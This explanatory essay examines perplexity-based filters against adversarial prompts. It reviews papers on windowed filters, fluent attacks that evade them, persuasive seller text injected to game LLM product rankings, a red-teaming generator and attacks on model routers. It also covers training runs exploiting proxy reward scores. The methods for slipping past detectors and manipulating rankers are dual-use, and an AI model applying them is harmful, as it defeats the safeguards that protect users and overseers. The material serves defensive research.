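An attacker can keep the perplexity of a whole prompt low by combining gibberish with enough ordinary text. Suppose a 200-token request averages 3 nats of surprise per token, and the attacker adds 20 tokens of gibberish at 9 nats each. The average rises only to about 3.5 nats, so the perplexity goes from 20 to 35, which is still unremarkable. A windowed filter splits the prompt into short windows, often of ten tokens, scores each one separately, and flags the prompt if any score exceeds a threshold. In this example, the highest-scoring window has a perplexity of about 8,100.

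The defender scores ordinary text and sets the threshold either just above the highest perplexity found or at a level that flags an acceptable share of that text, such as 1%. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, used the highest perplexity among harmful requests with no attack string attached, so their filter let those requests through and could be triggered only by what the attacker had added.

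The test used 20-token strings from the leading attack of the time. These strings had raised the share of harmful requests answered by one model, Vicuna, from 5% to 79%. Across five models, the plain filter let through at most 1% of the attacks, and the windowed filter let through none.

Averaged over the five models, the plain filter also flagged 6% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter flagged 9%. On one model, the windowed filter flagged 16%. Jain and colleagues considered these rates too high to simply refuse every flagged prompt, and suggested sending flagged prompts to further checks.

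### When the attacker also had to keep perplexity low

Jain and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew about the filter by adding low perplexity to the optimiser's objective. As they gave perplexity more weight, the attack soon worked less often than the harmful request did with no attack string. At the largest weight where the attack still had any effect, nearly all the strings passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. In the most successful variant they tried, the attack worked 52% of the time and passed the windowed filter 32% of the time. An attack has to do both, so at most 32% of these attacks could have succeeded against a model with the windowed filter.

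This is good evidence that the shrinkage claim held for the optimisers of 2023. The constraint removed nearly everything they could find, and they did not find fluent replacements, though such replacements may have existed. Jain and colleagues likewise warned that text optimisers might improve rapidly, or might not.

Attacks later became fluent, and whole-prompt perplexity lost much of its value as a warning. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) compared 1,012 attacks with 1,012 ordinary prompts chosen to have similar perplexity. They measured how often a detector gives a random attack a higher score than a random ordinary prompt, where guessing gives 50%. Whole-prompt perplexity ranked the attack higher 46% to 51% of the time across six models, a result that the matching made almost inevitable. The best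 windowed filter for each model still ranked it higher 77% to 91% of the time.

Their own detector looks for small changes that persist. At each token t it measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, compares this with the usual level in the system prompt, and keeps a running total,

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + Z_t),

where Z_t is the standardised difference. In ordinary text the differences tend to cancel and the total keeps returning to zero. In an attack string the model is often slightly more uncertain than usual for many tokens in a row, so the total climbs even if no single window looks odd. This detector scored 82% to 91%. It did better than the windowed filter on four models, the same on one and slightly worse on one.

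An attack can read as ordinary text and still leave a statistical trace. The displacement claim tends to leave this out when form is taken to mean what a reader can see. The figures probably overstate detection a little, since 200 of the 1,012 attacks came from the older method that writes gibberish. Alshaalan and Rodrigues also warn that attackers could adapt by keeping the shift in uncertainty small.

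### Ordinary text that looks strange

A perplexity filter depends on its threshold, which is hard to set because the perplexity of ordinary text varies a great deal. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) lists code, web addresses and mathematics as likely to cause false alarms, and predicts that the filter will work only against attacks that people can't read. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), an attack raised average perplexity in only 9 of 21 examples and maximum perplexity in only 2. Perplexity differed so much between examples that any threshold would have produced many errors. The researchers thought the filter could be useful alongside other defences but not by itself.

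### A perplexity gate beside a check for persuasion

*SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) builds such a combination for online shopping and search, where a language model ranks products or web pages by reading their descriptions. A seller can add text to its own listing to raise its rank. The model's ranking is the proxy score, and the true value is how well the product suits the buyer. In the attacks the paper studied, a language model wrote the added text and revised it up to five times. One attack, for a car engine hose, described in good English how the writer had tried several rival hoses and found them all inadequate. It moved the hose from tenth place to first. Over 1,152 attacks, the share of promoted listings in the top three rose from 17% to 57%.

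SCI-Defense flags a listing if any of its three gates fires, and moves it to the bottom of the ranking:

- The perplexity gate is a windowed filter with ten-token windows.
- The persuasion gate is an AI judge that scores appeals to authority, appeals to popularity, urgency, attacks on competitors, and narratives that lead the reader to a verdict.
- The relevance gate looks for stuffed keywords, unusual closeness to the query, and claims that contradict the listing's own rating.

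Yu and colleagues tested the defence with gates removed. "Reasoning" attacks imitate a step-by-step analysis, and "review" attacks imitate customer testimonials.

| Gates in use | Reasoning attacks caught | Review attacks caught | Honest texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 89.6% | 96.2% | 1.20% |
| No perplexity gate | 89.6% | 96.2% | 0.94% |
| No relevance gate | 89.6% | 96.2% | 1.15% |
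| No persuasion gate | 1.2% | 2.3% | 0.33% |
| Perplexity gate only | 0.9% | 2.1% | 0.28% |

The perplexity gate caught no additional attacks of this kind and raised a few false alarms. Yu and colleagues keep it for strings that don't argue at all, and tested it on 1,776 such strings released by other researchers. It caught 22% of them, while the persuasion gate caught none. The main problem was the threshold, which Yu and colleagues had set at a perplexity of 20,000 using their own listings. On the new collection, a threshold of about 8,800 would have flagged only 1% of honest text. With thresholds fitted to that collection, the gate would have caught 23% to 63% of the strings, depending on which model they came from. The optimiser that produced the strings was rewarded for fluency, but this did not hide them completely.

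The table supports half of the displacement claim, that once the text is fluent, the exploit lies in its content. A filter that tests only form misses nearly all such exploits. The other half, that these exploits are harder to detect, depends on what the defender checks. An AI judge with the right list of questions caught over 90% of the attacks, including 449 of the 467 that had pushed a listing into the top three.

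That success rate may not hold elsewhere. The same language model wrote the attacks, ranked the products and judged the persuasion, which may have made the attacks easier to recognise, although a stronger judge from the same family gave similar results. The attackers also had not adapted to the judge. The gates missed nearly all the fluent text that made no argument, catching 1 of 120 listings that claimed to suit every imaginable buyer and use, and about 2% of rewrites that only sounded more confident. Both kinds of text worked far less well than the arguments, but the long lists of uses still improved a listing's rank in 17.5% of searches.

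The experiment also can't show that a filter drives attackers towards persuasion, since these attacks had no perplexity limit to meet. They were fluent because a language model wrote them.

### A test generator that learned to write gibberish

Developers also attack their own models before release to find weaknesses they can fix. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write test prompts meant to draw harmful answers from a second model. The proxy score was a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how toxic the exchange was. The optimiser was a training run, as in most earlier sections.

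The classifier scored gibberish at about 0.2 to 0.3, well below the 0.5 that counted as a successful attack. But Kwon and colleagues trained the generator to write each prompt with probability proportional to its score, so that it would find many different weaknesses instead of repeating one. A small scoring error on a very large class of texts can then give that class most of the probability. If there are a million gibberish strings scoring 0.2 for every readable prompt scoring 0.9, the generator should write the readable prompt about once in 220,000 attempts. In the experiment, the unconstrained generator found no successful attacks.

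The researchers' remedy looks only at the worst part of a prompt, as a windowed filter does. They take the k tokens that the reference model finds least likely and average their log-probabilities,

M_k(y) = (1/k) · Σ log π_ref(y_t | earlier tokens),

and set the score to zero if the average falls below a threshold. They used k = 7 and found a threshold of around −10 worked well. Averaging several tokens leaves room for a rare name or an unusual word, which a rule about the single least likely token would forbid. At thresholds of −20 or below, which exclude very little, the generator again found nothing.

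They compared this rule with two alternatives, under both the standard training objective and a more stable one they developed. The table shows the number of distinct successful attacks among 1,024 prompts, counting prompts with similar meanings as one.

| Constraint | Standard objective | New objective |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Score multiplied by the reference model's probability | 14 | 20 |
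| Minimum total log-probability | 65 | 78 |
| Minimum for the least likely tokens | 67 | 108 |

Multiplying by the reference model's probability gives a target of the same form as the optimum under a KL penalty. This removed the gibberish but kept the generator close to prompts the reference model already wrote, so it found little variety. The two minimums exclude strange text without otherwise restricting the generator. The minimum on total log-probability penalises long prompts, because every extra token lowers the total. The minimum on the least likely tokens did clearly better under the new objective.

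With the rule about the least likely tokens, 83% to 86% of all prompts succeeded. The complete method, which also ignores small differences in score, had a 93% success rate and found 134 distinct attacks. An earlier method of the same type had a similar success rate but found only 18.

Two checks suggest that most of those successes were not fluent exploits of the classifier. When a different classifier judged the results, the success rate was 94%, with 107 distinct attacks. Kwon and colleagues also trained the target model to refuse the prompts they had found, and the earlier method's attacks then almost never worked on it. In contrast, 23% of the new attacks still worked on a model trained on the earlier method's prompts. The two classifiers may share some errors, and the researchers acknowledge that their method does not correct the classifier's biases.

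This result clearly supports the shrinkage claim. Adding the fluency rule made a generator that had produced nothing useful work as intended, and fluent exploits did not visibly replace the gibberish. The classifier was apparently much more reliable on readable prompts than on gibberish, which must be true for the support argument to hold.

### What carries over to training

An attacker who learns about a filter will try to get around it, whatever score it uses. A training run responds to a filter only if the filter changes the rewards. If a developer only logs high-perplexity outputs, avoiding them doesn't increase the reward, so the log remains a usable warning. If flagged outputs instead receive a score of zero, as in the test generator, training moves away from them, and both the gibberish and the warning disappear.

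A determined attacker also usually finds more exploits than training does, as with the attacks on reward models by Bukharin and colleagues. The fluent attacks on product rankings therefore show that such exploits exist and can be effective, but a training run would probably find fewer of them.

Whether fluency made attacks harder depends on the attacker's tools. Jain and colleagues allowed every attack about 513,000 model evaluations, so they measured how much less often attacks succeeded, but not how many more evaluations would have restored the original success rate. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025) tested attacks on routers, programs that decide which of several models should answer a query. One filter caught 97% of the original attacks with 3% false alarms. When the attacker also kept perplexity low, the filter caught none, and the attack succeeded about as often as before. In the shopping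 experiments, fluency took no extra effort because a language model wrote the text, but evading a length check made attacks less effective. Attacks cut to the length of an honest listing reached the top three less than 20% of the time, compared with 51% at full length.

Training a chatbot is closest to the shopping case. The optimiser that Jain and colleagues tested searched through strings of tokens, and a perplexity limit ruled out most of them because few are readable. The same limit rules out little of what a chatbot might write, since a chatbot already writes readable text before its training against a proxy score begins.
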